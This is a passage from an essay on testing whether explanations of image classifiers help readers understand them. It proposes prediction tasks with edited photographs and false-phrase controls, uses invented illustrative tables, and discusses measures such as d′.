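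*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the effect of the model's bad advice, so it doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

Trust is also a poor substitute for these measurements. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly explanations higher than raw feature-importance charts for trust, acceptance and usability. It also describes a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. A high trust score also doesn't show that people rely on the AI at the right times.

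### A reader test based on prediction

A better test is to have readers study explanations for one set of photographs and then predict the classifier's output on others. New photographs matter because an explanation can reveal the classifier's output for its own photograph without teaching the reader anything about the classifier.

The most informative questions use edited photographs. For the brambling, the evaluator could remove the seeds in one copy and turn the orange plumage grey in another, then ask readers whether each edit will change the classifier's label. A reader who believed the "birdseed" explanation would expect removing the seeds to change it. The correct answers come from running the classifier on both copies, so nobody has to judge the explanation.

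Software can produce many of these edits. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, use a system that extracts the visual concepts cited in a model's explanation of its own answer. The system then edits those concepts in the image and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. On 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the cited concepts and the ones that affected the answer. An evaluator could use the same kind of edit in a reader test, collecting people's predictions before revealing the model's output. The edits would still need the controls described earlier.

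The test should include photographs that the classifier gets wrong, such as the jay it labelled as a little blue heron. On an easy photograph, readers can predict the label just by recognising the animal. The evaluator also needs one group with no explanation and another with plausible false phrases. The false phrases should fit the photograph and match the real ones in length and style, but have no measurable effect on the classifier. This invented example shows the number of correct predictions for 100 photographs:

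| What readers saw | Ordinary photographs (60) | Classifier errors (20) | Edited photographs (20) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57 | 4 | 10 | 71 |
| Plausible false phrases | 58 | 2 | 7 | 67 |
| Tested phrases | 57 | 9 | 15 | 81 |

The ordinary photographs show almost no benefit from the tested phrases, so a test made up only of them would have missed it. If the false phrases had also raised the total to 81, the improvement would have come from something other than their content, such as closer attention to the photographs.

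When readers predict whether an edit will change the label, the evaluator should also separate their ability to tell which edits change it from a general tendency to expect change. Suppose that readers without an explanation predict a change for 50% of the edits that change the label and 30% of those that don't, while readers with an explanation do so for 70% and 50%. The explanation leads readers to catch more of the real changes, but only because they expect change more often. Their ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart, measured by d′ (here the difference between the z values of the two percentages), is 0.52 in both cases.

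Kayser and colleagues regard users' ability to predict the model's output as the closest measure of full transparency, but they consider it poorly suited to radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations are specific to a diagnosis. They instead measured the accuracy of clinicians working with the model. That is the right measure for improving diagnoses, but it can't replace a prediction test for understanding the classifier, because users can make better decisions without learning its reasons. Predicting the effect of a single edit is also more manageable than predicting a complete set of diagnoses.

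Two of Kayser and colleagues' precautions are useful for either measure. Their statistical model accounted for differences between participants and between X-rays, and they randomised the order of the conditions so that practice and fatigue would not favour one type of explanation.

### What to show beside each phrase

Readers would have a better chance of avoiding these mistakes if the explanation displayed its evidence. Each phrase needs its measured influence, the score of its controls, and an example where a natural reading of the phrase gives the wrong prediction. For "zebra", with invented numbers, the display might look like this:

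| Phrase | Fall in the zebra logit when removed | Largest fall among 19 controls | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped coat | 2.4 | 0.3 | A horse in a striped blanket is still labelled "horse" |
| Trees behind the animal (search word: "running") | 0.8 | 0.3 | A zebra on open sand is still labelled "zebra" |

"Muddy ground", with a fall of 0.2, would not appear as a reason because one of the controls produced a larger fall. The second row replaces RLPO's search word with a description of the images. The display should include those images so that readers can check the new name. It should also state whether the numbers are for one photograph or an average over the class.

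To warn readers about omissions, the evaluator can remove all the listed concepts together and report the result. If the classifier still predicts "zebra", something outside the list is enough for that prediction, and the display should include this finding.

These additions follow from the errors described above, but they also need testing, because more numbers may only make an explanation look more scientific. An evaluator can check this by adding a group to the reader test that sees the same phrases without the numbers and examples.
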